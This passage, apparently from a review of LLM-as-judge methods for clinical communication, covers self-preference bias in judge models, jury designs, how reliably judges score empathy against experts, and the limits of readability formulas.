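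Pombal and colleagues also measured the effect on final scores. For each model, they took the gap between the judge's score and the reference score, then subtracted the judge's average gap across all 12 models. The last column below gives the result for each judge's own answers, on a 100-point scale.

| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio | Points added to own score |
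|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 | +10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.93 | +1.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.0% | 31.1% | 0.80 | +2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 | −0.2 |

Six of the 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1, and four had a ratio clearly below 1. Self-preference on health questions is therefore common but not universal.

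Judges can rank differently by ratio than by points. GPT-5 has a higher ratio than Gemma 4B but a smaller bonus, because it wrongly passes few failures of any kind. A bonus of 4.6 points can still change the order of closely matched models.

The points a judge adds to its own score also need to be compared with the points other judges add to that score. Llama 4 Scout added 2.6 points to its own score, but five unrelated judges added more, so Scout's bonus is not evidence of self-preference. The bonuses that Gemma 4B and GPT-5 added to their own scores do stand out, because judges from other families added at most 4.9 points to Gemma 4B's score and 1.9 to GPT-5's.

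GPT-5 wrote the best answers in the study, and a strong model's mistakes may be subtler and harder for any judge to catch. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing only criteria that both GPT-5 and one other capable model had failed. As the judge, GPT-5 still wrongly marked these criteria as met 1.30 to 1.46 times as often for its own answers as for the other model's, depending on which model it was compared with.

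Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five models, one from each family, instead of clinicians to decide which criteria an answer had failed. This is a weakness because a mistake shared by most of the voters counts as correct. The vote can also hide self-preference, because one of the voters comes from the judge's own family. When the researchers excluded each judge's family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and the ratio for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, itself one of the voters, rose from 1.00 to 1.26. The lead author works at the health company Sword Health, but none of the 12 models is the company's own.

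Pombal and colleagues sorted the criteria by theme, such as communication or emergency referrals, and separately by the quality they measure, such as accuracy or communication quality. The communication theme strengthened self-preference more than any other theme, multiplying the odds of an undeserved pass for the judge's own text by a further 6.5, but this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval about 1.1 to 38). Criteria that measured communication quality showed no such effect. The study therefore gives reason to suspect self-preference when judges score communication, but does not provide a dependable estimate of its size.

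A judge model can be biased even when the criteria are precise. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, running the code shows whether it passes each test. As a judge, GPT-5 still wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code failed, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as "no commas", self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than in checklist scoring or direct rating. A hospital that has to use a related judge would do better to avoid pairwise comparison.

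The study also gives some evidence about the causes. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open judges to guess which outputs were their own. On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judges recognized and 0.72 for those they did not. On HealthBench it was 1.01 and 0.78, a smaller difference in the same direction. Familiarity explained less, since the ratio was still 1.48 for programming and 1.03 for HealthBench among outputs with low perplexity for the judge, whoever wrote them.

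### How much depends on authorship

Some apparent self-preference may be a preference for long answers. *The Unreliable Judges*, a medRxiv preprint from June 2026, compared 71 human experts with six language models as raters of free-text answers. The models showed a strong self-preference, yet neither they nor the experts could reliably distinguish AI responses from human ones. Only the models' scores correlated with answer length and vocabulary variety.

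The researchers tested whether length caused the bias by steering the judge, which means directly altering its internal activity, and identified wordiness as a major cause. When they also paired each answer with the wrong question, long answers kept their high scores but short ones lost theirs. A judge like this might still give the 150-word nodule reply a good score if it were paired with a question about a sore knee.

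If length is the cause, switching to an unrelated judge that also favors longer answers will not help. However, the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested gave padded answers lower scores.

A judge model can also appear to prefer its own answers when a question is too hard for it. If it answers a maths question wrongly and then picks its own answer over a correct one, it may be favouring itself or it may be guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these possibilities by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the extra preference for the judge's own wrong answer counts as self-preference.

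When this baseline was applied to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant, and on average about 90% of the measured effect disappeared. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave its own wrong answers an average 36% chance of winning, but almost none of that remained after the correction. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, 23 of the original 65 percentage points remained, which is still a substantial bias.

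The correction removed 99% of the effect in mathematics, but only 79% for open-ended instructions and 68% for questions about truthfulness. Patient communication resembles the open-ended tasks more than it resembles mathematics, so their lower percentages are probably the better guide to how much the correction would remove there. On those tasks, however, Roytburg and colleagues relied on other models to decide which answer was worse. Most of their judges were older models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and none of the material was clinical.

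Their result does not overturn the HealthBench findings. The ratio that Pombal and colleagues used already compares how a judge treats its own failures with how it treats those of other models, and GPT-5's excess persisted on criteria that both models had failed. But the correction does change how an evaluator should respond to a suspicious result. If a judge passes bad medical advice from every writer, it needs more medical knowledge or a correct answer to compare against. Replacing it with another company's model that has the same gaps in knowledge will not help.

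Judges can differ for reasons unrelated to who wrote the text. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, November 2026) compared judges trained to have different characters, meaning different dispositions and values. A judge's character shifted its scores on identical stories. Judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly, and belonging to the same family did not help a judge recognize the author's character. Stories are very different from portal messages, but developers now train character deliberately, and a judge trained to be warm may well apply a different standard for how much sympathy a reply needs. Comparing a clinician's score from one judge with a model's score from another is therefore unsafe, even if neither judge wrote any of the replies.

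### An unrelated judge, a hidden source or medical training

It is easy to choose a judge from a different model family than the writer's, and doing so removes the most obvious conflict of interest. A judge can also favour other models in its own family. On HealthBench, Gemma 4B as judge added 8.5 points to the score of Gemma 12B and 5.8 to that of Gemma 27B. *Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution* (Philipp et al., 2026) also found that judges of medical answers favoured models with a related architecture, whatever the language.

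A hospital first has to find out which model wrote the replies, and a product's brand name may not reveal it. If clinicians edited a model's drafts, the hospital has to identify that model too, because its phrasing can survive the editing. Even models from different developers can be related to some degree, since developers train on similar data and sometimes on one another's outputs. However, Soumik found that preferences between Gemini and Claude text varied from judge to judge and did not consistently favour the judge's own model family.

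An unrelated judge may still prefer machine writing in general, which is a serious problem when it compares a chatbot's text with a clinician's. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* tested open models on German clinical text and found that they preferred model-written to human-written text. Replacing the expert panel with a judge reversed the winner in 42% of pairwise comparisons (95% interval 27% to 58%). An unrelated judge may be enough for ranking two chatbots, but an evaluator comparing a chatbot with a clinician also needs human ratings of both.

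Hiding the source of a text takes almost no effort and prevents the judge from reacting to a name, but it leaves the style unchanged. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, GPT-4o ranked anonymized outputs from three models, including its own, and its ratings still differed markedly from those of the medical professionals. The researchers suspected that it had recognized its own writing, but they did not test this. *The Unreliable Judges* suggests that self-preference may not require recognition, because its judges showed self-preference although they were poor at telling human from AI text.

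An evaluator could paraphrase every reply to disguise its author. This might be reasonable when the judge is checking for a medical fact, but when the criterion is warmth or clarity, paraphrasing changes what the judge should score.

Extra medical training may make a judge model more accurate about follow-up scans, which should help with the knowledge errors that Roytburg and colleagues describe. There is less reason to expect it to improve the model's judgments of tone. Medical training does not make a model independent of its family. Google built MedGemma from its Gemma models, so a hospital should treat it as part of the Gemma family until a test shows otherwise. Both Pombal and colleagues and Roytburg and colleagues tested general-purpose judges, so the self-preference of medical judges remains uncertain.

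Longer reasoning can make a judge more accurate, but it does not reliably reduce self-preference, so it can't replace choosing an independent judge. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the correct verdict 84% of the time at its default setting and 92% with high reasoning effort. Its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference for some models and increased it for others, notably the Qwen models.

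Changing the prompt has shown more promise. When Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers one quality at a time instead of choosing an overall winner, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. But a finer breakdown is not always better, since on IFEval, giving judges one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than giving them the whole list at once.

Published rankings of judges are also a limited guide. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, some of the 21 judges changed rank by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another. A judge that does well on general questions may do badly on portal messages, so a hospital should compare a few candidates on its own material.

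### What a jury fixes

A jury combines the verdicts of several judges by averaging their scores, taking the median or counting votes. An odd number of judges makes tied votes less likely. *MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical tests for language models, used a jury of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B to limit the influence of any one company's model. Each model rated an answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the final score was the average of the nine ratings.

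A jury reduces errors that its members make independently. If three judges each give a wrong pass-or-fail verdict 10% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. A jury also dilutes the bias of a single member. If one of three judges adds 0.6 of a point to its own model's replies and the others add nothing, the average score for those replies is 0.2 too high. But if all three add 0.6 to any long reply, the average for long replies is still 0.6 too high.

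The results of Pombal and colleagues fit this account. On the programming problems, replacing GPT-5 as the judge with a five-family vote that included GPT-5 cut the ratio for GPT-5's answers from 20 to 4.2. On IFEval the ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10, but this change was too uncertain to be a clear improvement. On instructions that all 12 models had failed to follow, any pass is an error, so judges can agree beyond chance only by making the same mistakes, and their agreement was above chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31). *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that juries made of repeated samples also add little when the errors are correlated.

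*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026), a South African study of 300 real hospital cases, is the most detailed clinical test of a jury. Panels of two specialists agreed on a diagnosis for each case, then scored 300 diagnoses by language models and 30 by the treating doctors. A jury of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored the same diagnoses from 1 to 5 on four measures, including patient safety. A second set of human panels rescored 30 of the model diagnoses so the researchers could compare the jury with other experts.

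The jury scored more strictly than the panels of human specialists. Its members' average scores ranged from 2.5 to 3.3 across the four measures, compared with 3.0 to 3.7 for the human panels. But the jury ranked the competing sources in much the same order as the first panels did (Kendall's tau was 0.78, where 1 means an identical order). Its members did not detectably favour diagnoses from their own company's models, with the largest average difference being 0.04 points.

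Rouillard and colleagues defined a dangerous miss as a diagnosis that the first panel scored 1 or 2 for safety and another evaluator scored at least three points higher. The jury missed 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses and the second human panels missed 16.7%, although the human figure is based on a small part of a set of only 30 diagnoses. The jury was no safer than its best member, o3, which missed 3.2% on its own. At least one member made a dangerous miss in eight cases, and a majority did in five of them. The average of the three scores was still dangerously high in four of the eight.

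These results support using juries to score diagnoses, but the absence of self-preference may not carry over to scoring communication. The jury's prompt included the specialists' diagnosis and reasoning as the correct answer. A judge that can compare a reply with an answer key has less need to rely on its own beliefs, which are the source of shared errors. An older study, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), also found no significant self-preference when judges had reference answers. In the nodule case, a clinician could write a key for the content, such as a repeat CT in 6 to 12 months, but no key can specify how much reassurance an anxious patient needs, so judges have to use their own standards for tone. Rouillard and colleagues cite a Rwandan evaluation in which the best judges matched experts on only 4 of 11 criteria.

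Juries can also fail to distinguish one quality from another. In *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, a jury of models from three companies rated 80 summaries for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. The jury's scores had an average correlation of 0.87 with the experts' scores for the same quality, higher than the 0.82 between one expert and the rest. But their correlation with the experts' scores for the other qualities was almost as high, at 0.85, so the jury was mostly measuring overall quality. A hospital that asks such a jury to score empathy and accuracy separately may get nearly the same score for both.

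Using three judges costs more than using one, and is most worthwhile when no available judge is clearly independent of the writers. A judge from a writer's own model family is best left out, since averaging only dilutes its bias. The individual scores are worth keeping alongside the average because they show where the judges disagree. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues reduced self-preference by removing criteria on which judges often disagreed. In a clinical evaluation, it would be better to send those criteria to a clinician than to delete them, since a disputed criterion about tone may still matter to patients. The clinician should also read a sample of the unanimous verdicts, because judges that share a bias can agree on a wrong verdict.

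## Scoring empathy

Empathy can mean what a clinician feels, what a patient feels on reading a reply, or what the reply expresses. A judge reads only the reply, so *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) studies "empathic communication". The paper defines this as acknowledging and responding sensitively to someone's emotions, experiences and perspectives, with the aim of making that person feel understood.

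### What text can show

A written reply can name a feeling ("that sounds frightening"), validate it ("anyone would worry"), ask about it ("what worries you most?") or offer support ("call me on Monday and we'll go through the scan"). An expression of concern such as "I'm so sorry" is a sign of affective empathy, and an accurate restatement of the patient's worry is a sign of cognitive empathy. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), judges scored the two separately, each from 1 to 3. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed list of ten tactics that a reader can mark in a text: validation, paraphrasing, questions, advice, information, offers of help, encouragement, stories from the writer's life, expressions of the writer's feelings, and attempts to reframe the problem.

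The writer's feelings are harder to infer. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (2026), 968 people tried to support a language model that played someone with realistic troubles. They reported feeling empathy but systematically failed to express it. The clinician who wrote 30 words about the nodule may also have cared a great deal, so a low empathy score describes the message rather than the writer.

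A patient's experience of a reply also depends on who they think wrote it. People feel less heard by a reply attributed to AI than by a comparable one attributed to a human, so two replies can deserve the same score but affect their readers differently.

Transcripts of visits also omit voice and gesture, so dropping an item such as "speaks warmly" is safer than letting the judge guess. Dhillon and colleagues, for example, dropped their non-verbal items.

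### The habits of model-written empathy

Empathy written by language models follows a recognizable pattern. Gueorguieva and colleagues collected replies to 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Hired writers with a background in psychology wrote some of the replies, and GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 wrote the rest. The models paraphrased the post in at least 97% of their replies and validated the person's feelings in at least 90%, but asked a question in at most 11%.

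The models also used these tactics in a fairly fixed order. A typical reply may open with "I'm sorry". It then alternates paraphrase with validation, moves on to advice and information, and returns to encouragement before giving more advice. This template fitted 83% to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the hired writers'. On a further 1,000 posts, it fitted 60% to 83% of the replies from three newer models, including GPT-4o, and 6% of the top-rated comments by Reddit users. The model's nodule reply is a mild example, which opens with validation, gives information and closes with an offer of support. It doesn't ask the patient any questions.

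Readers liked the replies that followed the template. In the first study, the models' average empathy ratings were 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the hired writers. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) suggest in their systematic review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, that phrases such as "I'm sorry you're going through this" contribute to high ratings like these. Each habit could also raise a score without helping the patient.

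| Habit | How it could raise a score without better care | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | The judge takes a familiar phrase as proof of concern | Inferred |
| Validation in every reply | The reply earns credit even if the patient expressed no distress, or drew a mistaken conclusion from it | Inferred |
| Steady positivity | Encouragement looks supportive even if the patient wants the distress acknowledged | Judge and human scores differ, but nobody has isolated the cause |
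| Greater length | A long reply suggests effort and has room for more empathic phrases | Tested on human raters, with mixed results |

Length may help explain why chatbots' replies score higher on empathy, but it can't be the whole explanation. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which medical students rated answers to plastic surgery patients. ChatGPT's full answers scored higher on empathy than the clinicians' answers, while its brief ones did not differ significantly from them. That fits a preference for length, though shortening an answer also removes content. But in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study, readers found Llama's replies more empathetic than those of hired writers, even though Llama's averaged 147 words and the writers' averaged 234. When language models are the judges, whether they favour longer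 or shorter text depends on the model.

*EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), a study of Japanese dialogues about living with chronic illness, shows the problem with positivity. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge, gave OpenAI's o3-pro 5 out of 5 for general empathy on all 100 dialogues, while crowdworkers gave the same dialogues an average of 4.03. A smaller DeepSeek model averaged 4.25 from the judge and 4.04 from the crowdworkers. The judge therefore scored o3-pro 0.75 points higher than a model that the crowdworkers found just as empathetic.

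The researchers then read the dialogues on which the judge and people differed most. The crowdworkers wanted the supporter to recognize the patient's pain, but o3-pro tended to offer optimism and solutions. In one case it pointed out the patient's mistake and added that there was still time to correct it. This is a plausible explanation for the gap, but the researchers did not test it by changing the tone of any reply, and they did not limit the length of replies.

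Routine validation can do harm when the patient is wrong. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*, Matthew Groh, a co-author of Kumar and colleagues' study, gives the example "You did everything right, this had nothing to do with you". That sentence would be kind but dangerous if said to a patient who stopped taking blood thinners because they felt well, and a judge scoring only empathy might reward it.

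The evidence that stock phrases inflate empathy scores is weaker, because it is inferred from how judges seem to work. Li and colleagues conclude that judges use cues in the text to imitate what scoring looks like, rather than reliably applying a rubric as a set of rules. Groh says judges are skilled at "identifying the grammar and idioms of empathic expression". A judge with that skill could easily give credit for an idiom that the writer used out of habit. The direct test is to insert a stock phrase into a text, change nothing else, and compare the scores.

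*From Generation to Collaboration* (Luo, Harandizadeh et al., 2026) comes close to such a test. It used 163 real portal messages from men who had had surgery for prostate cancer, along with their physicians' replies, which averaged 66 words. Four models either wrote new replies or edited the physicians' replies to sound more empathetic. Two judge models, Qwen3 and Llama 3, compared the results with the originals and rated the model's version more empathetic in over 90% of pairs, even though they could declare a tie. Both judges belong to model families that also produced some of the replies, but text from Gemini and Mistral won by similar margins, so self-preference is unlikely to be the main reason.

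Some of that preference is deserved, since the models had instructions to add empathy. But they also added other content, some of it possibly inaccurate, which an empathy score alone does not detect. Two urologists found possible fabrications or clinical inaccuracies in 32 of the 163 replies that Llama 3.1 had edited, including unrequested follow-up advice and false reassurance. When Luo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for "extreme" rather than ordinary empathy, the share of its medical facts supported by the physician's reply fell from 91% to 78%.

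### How closely judges agree with experts

Kumar and colleagues' study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* is the most detailed test of how judges rate empathic communication. It used 200 text conversations in which one party describes a personal problem and the other tries to help. Fifty came from each of four datasets, and each dataset had its own scoring framework.

- **Empathetic Dialogues** has three items, on empathy, relevance and fluency, each rated from 1 to 5.
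- **EPITOME** has three levels for each of three acts: expressing warmth or concern, exploring the person's experiences, and communicating an understanding of them.
- **Perceived Empathy** has nine items on a seven-point scale. Most ask how far a reply would make the person feel understood, validated, accepted and so on.
- **Lend an Ear** has six items rated from 1 to 5. Three describe things to do, such as encouraging the person to say more, and three describe things to avoid: unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself, and dismissing emotions.

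Three experts in communication, a large group of crowdworkers and three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) rated the conversations. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which suits scales because it treats a near miss as less serious than a wide one:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The weight of each disagreement is the square of the difference between the two scores, so a disagreement between 2 and 4 counts four times as much as one between 2 and 3.

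Across the 21 items, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between experts and crowdworkers.

The first two figures are not quite comparable because Kumar and colleagues compared the experts with one another in pairs, but compared the model with the median of all three experts' ratings. A median is steadier than any one person's rating, so it is easier to agree with. The model came close to the experts, but the extra 0.02 does not show that it was as reliable as one of them. Its lead over the crowdworkers is better supported because both were compared with the same median.

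The items differ a great deal.

| What the raters judged | Between experts | Model and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Explores the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Encourages the person to elaborate | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Shows understanding of feelings (the single "empathy" item) | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Dismisses emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 |
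| Demonstrates understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Validates emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Communicates an understanding of experiences and feelings | 0.29 | 0.59 |

Experts agree well on visible acts such as asking a question or giving advice. They agree much less on whether a reply demonstrates understanding, which requires guessing the writer's intentions and the reader's state of mind. There is no firm standard for checking a judge's scores on such items, even if the judge is consistent.

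The model was worst at spotting dismissal, and missing a dismissive remark matters more in a clinic than missing a compliment. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats a personal loss as something everyone goes through. Four crowdworkers gave it four different labels, including validation. "Nodules are very common", in the model's nodule reply, is similarly ambiguous because it could comfort one patient and make another feel dismissed.

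Splitting empathy into more items helps only if the items measure different things. For eight of the nine Perceived Empathy items, the other items predicted more than 90% of the variation in the experts' ratings (a variance inflation factor above 10). Asking a judge whether a patient would feel "validated", "affirmed" and "accepted" mostly measures the same thing.

None of these conversations were clinical. Strangers discussed matters such as work, money and family, and in Lend an Ear a language model played the person in trouble. The frameworks also do not transfer directly to clinical conversations. For example, Lend an Ear penalizes supporters for unsolicited advice, but a patient who asks about a lung nodule usually wants to know what to do next.

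### Clinical conversations are harder

Therapy depends heavily on the relationship between therapist and client, which is difficult for judges to score. Genovese and colleagues describe a study of 859 online text sessions between 9 counsellors and 82 clients. Four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, rated the working alliance, which covers agreement on goals, cooperation on the tasks of therapy, and the emotional bond. GPT-4's ratings correlated best with those of human experts, at about 0.50 overall and 0.47 on the bond.

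It reached that level only with detailed scoring guidelines and an instruction to extract evidence before scoring. Detailed guidelines raised the models' correlations by about 24% on average, and raised GPT-4's by 76% on one subtle item, whether counsellor and client liked each other. This is one of the more useful findings on empathy, because a hospital can write better guidelines far more easily than it can obtain a better judge.

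Empathy is even harder to score in face-to-face visits. Bedmutha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Understand Social Behavior in Clinical Conversations?*, used 91 primary care visits recorded between 2002 and 2006. Trained coders had rated each three-minute stretch for signals such as warmth, dominance, empathy and irritation. The researchers turned 20 of these signals into yes-or-no questions and had three models answer them from the transcript alone. One question, for example, was whether the clinician showed more empathy than average.

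Most signals were lopsided, with nearly all stretches on one side of the line, so the researchers reported balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Guessing and answering "yes" every time both score 0.5. The best combination of model and prompt, Llama 3.1 405B with a few worked examples, averaged 0.588. It scored 0.623 on the clinician's empathy and 0.545 on warmth. BERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on the coders' ratings, averaged 0.753 on the 17 signals with enough examples to learn from. It scored 0.785 on empathy and 0.842 on warmth.

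BERT also had only text, so the lack of audio does not fully explain Llama's poor result. Much of what the coders meant by warmth was at least partly detectable in the words, but the prompt did not specify what to look for. BERT may also have learned patterns particular to these coders or visits. Because the recordings were confidential, Bedmutha and colleagues ran every model on their own machines and tested no commercial ones. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models may do better, though these results do not show how much.

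Empathy can be easier to score in short written answers. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* used a judge to score language models' answers to eye patients' questions. On a sample of 640 ratings, the judge's kappa for empathy was 0.79 with a senior ophthalmologist and 0.74 with a trainee, compared with only 0.65 between the two doctors. This is much better than the 49% match on empathy that Genovese and colleagues report for older open models. However, every answer came from a model, so the study cannot show whether the judge would score a clinician's plainer style fairly. Luo and colleagues included physicians' replies and checked their judges against three patients who had undergone the same operation. The alignment scores were 0.57 and 0.55, up from 0.23 for an earlier method that did not allow ties. Their prompt did not define empathy, so adding a definition is an obvious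 improvement to try.

### Who found the models more empathetic?

Like judges, people tend to prefer model-written empathy. Richter and colleagues reviewed 10 studies of language models in communication between physicians and patients, and found that AI replies were rated more empathetic than physicians' replies by about one standard deviation (standardized difference 1.02, 95% interval 0.44 to 1.60). If both sets of ratings followed bell curves of equal width, a random AI reply would outscore a random physician's reply about 76% of the time.

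Eight of the 10 studies measured empathy, but only four gave figures that the reviewers could pool. Those four disagree widely.

| Questions about | Who rated empathy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General health, from a German online platform | 64 patients, and physicians separately | Patients gave ChatGPT 4.18 and physicians 2.70, out of 5 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 1,133 people with the disease | ChatGPT ahead by 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50 |
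| Autism, in Chinese | Health professionals | ChatGPT ahead |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | Several evaluators | ChatGPT 3.98 and physicians 3.95, out of 5 |

The average of a large gap and almost no gap is not a good forecast for any particular hospital. Leaving out the bowel disease study raises the pooled difference to about 1.25.

Howcroft and colleagues pooled 13 studies, some of which are also in Richter and colleagues' review, and found a difference of 0.87. They note that the raters were proxies for the patients who had asked the questions. Some were patients with the same disease, and others were clinicians, students or members of the public. Fourteen of the 15 studies they reviewed used unvalidated measures, usually a single question. One question was "How empathetic or friendly is the response?", on which a cheerful reply could score well without showing empathy.

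The definition of empathy could change whether clinicians or language models score higher. In one dermatology study, coders counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgment and compassion. Clinicians used more of these expressions in total, but Google's Med-PaLM 2 used more expressions of compassion. In a second dermatology study, physicians rated the human replies as more empathetic.

A model's empathy score depends as much on the human replies it is compared with as on the model itself. In the best-known study, physicians answering strangers on a public forum wrote 52 words on average, against 211 for ChatGPT. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* used replies from an online therapy programme instead. Clinicians who did not know the source of each reply rated the model's only slightly higher on empathy, and both averaged around 4 out of 5. Most of the models in these reviews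 were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced.

Mishuris, Murray and Pandita (2026) accept the review's finding in their reply, *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, but question its use. They argue that perceived empathy is not the same as trust or safety, and that none of the studies measured trust directly. They also point out that empathy in routine care involves timing and adapting to what the patient reveals, as well as tone. A result from the bowel disease study in Richter and colleagues' review supports them. ChatGPT matched the physicians on empathy overall but fell behind in excerpts from consultations with several turns.

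The main concern is safety. In the German study, patients gave high ratings to a few ChatGPT answers that physicians judged potentially harmful. ChatGPT gave fewer harmful answers than the human experts did, so the study doesn't support preferring the experts' replies. But it shows that a patient's approval is not enough to establish that an answer is safe, and a judge trained or tuned to match that approval would have the same limitation.

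### When judges and people share a bias

Comparing a judge with human raters cannot reveal a bias they share. Suppose the clinician's nodule reply deserves 4.0 for the care it offers and the model's deserves 3.7, but stock phrases in the model's reply raise its score by 0.6 with both the judge and the raters. Both will score the clinician's reply 4.0 and the model's 4.3, so they will agree perfectly while ranking the replies in the wrong order.

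In the equation score = quality + *b* + *e*, the reference raters define quality. If they over-reward a style, their error becomes part of the quality term, and the judge's *b* is zero. Recruiting more raters of the same kind does not remove that error.

An evaluator who wants to know which reply readers find kinder can rely on their preference for validation. That preference becomes a bias when the evaluator uses the same score to measure understanding, safety or good care.

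The meaning of agreement also depends on who the raters are. For six of the Perceived Empathy items, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who sought support. These agreed modestly with the crowdworkers' ratings (median weighted kappa 0.33) and hardly at all with the experts' (0.11). The researchers suggest that support-seekers and crowdworkers may both inflate their scores out of politeness, which would make their ratings agree without shared insight. Even so, a judge that closely matches experts may not accurately reflect how patients feel.

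To find a shared bias, an evaluator needs evidence that does not depend on anyone's impression of the prose. For the nodule reply, the evaluator could check whether the patient can say when the next scan is due after reading it, and whether the patient calls back with the same question. Mishuris and colleagues propose tracking such behaviour, including follow-up questions and adherence to the plan, alongside validated surveys of trust. Having the same people rate a series of replies would also help, because a template that reads as kind in one message might read as mechanical by the fifth, and single-message ratings cannot show this.

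### Rewriting a vague item

Many rubrics contain an item like "The reply is empathetic (1 to 5)". Faced with the two nodule replies, a judge might well give the model a 5 and the clinician a 2, and nobody could say which words made the difference. Three observable items can replace it:

1. The reply acknowledges the patient's worry about the scan.
2. The reply asks what concerns the patient, or invites questions.
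3. The reply offers a specific form of help, such as whom to contact and when. A general statement of support does not count.

| Item | Clinician's reply | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the worry | No | Yes: "it is natural to feel anxious" |
| Asks or invites questions | No | No |
| Offers specific help | Yes: "Call me if you cough up blood or lose weight" | Yes: "contact us if you notice a new cough" |
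| Total | 1 | 2 |

The model still scores higher, as it should on this rubric, because the clinician ignored the patient's fear. The gap now comes from one identifiable sentence. Neither "We are here to support you" nor the extra length adds to the score. A clinician could match the model's score by adding "I know this is worrying to read", and either source could score higher by asking a question, which models rarely did in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study.

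The three items are not equally dependable. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that judges and experts will agree readily on the second, since questions are easy to spot. The first is closer to "validates emotions", on which agreement among the experts was only 0.39. It is also the easiest to satisfy with a stock phrase. One safeguard is to give credit only once per reply, and only when the quoted words refer to something in the patient's message. Dismissive or falsely reassuring language needs a separate item, and a clinician should check the model's verdicts on it, since the model reached only 0.17 on dismissal.

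## Scoring jargon and plain language

A rubric item such as "The reply is clear (1 to 5)" combines three problems that can occur separately: long sentences and words that slow the reader down, medical terms that the writer doesn't explain, and wording that the patient misunderstands. Patients may misunderstand even short sentences made of familiar words. For example, a patient could easily take "Your test was positive" as good news.

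Reading difficulty, unexplained jargon and patient understanding need separate measurements. A formula can estimate reading difficulty, and a model judge or a person can count unexplained terms, but finding out whether patients understood requires asking readers.

### What a readability formula misses

Readability formulas estimate difficulty from features that a program can count. Health researchers most often use the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which gives its result as a US school grade:

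grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

US health bodies advise writing for patients at about a sixth-grade reading level or below. But the readability formula does not measure meaning, as two invented messages about the same event show.

> Your MI was caused by a clot. We put in a stent.

> You had a heart attack. A blood clot blocked the flow of blood to your heart. We put in a small tube to keep the artery open.

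| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 12 | 27 |
| Sentences | 2 | 3 |
| Syllables | 13 | 31 |
| Words per sentence | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Syllables per word | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| Grade | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The clearer message scores two grades harder. "MI" stands for myocardial infarction, a heart attack, and counts as two syllables. Writing out the term would raise the first message to about grade 4, so the abbreviation lowers the grade even though it is probably harder for a patient to understand than the full term.

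The nodule replies show the same problem. The clinician's reply scores about grade 3 and the model's about grade 6, although only the model's explains what a nodule is. Punctuation alone can also change the score. Adding a full stop after "Yours is 6 mm" lowers the clinician's score by a whole grade. The grade of a speech transcript therefore depends partly on where the typist chose to end the sentences.

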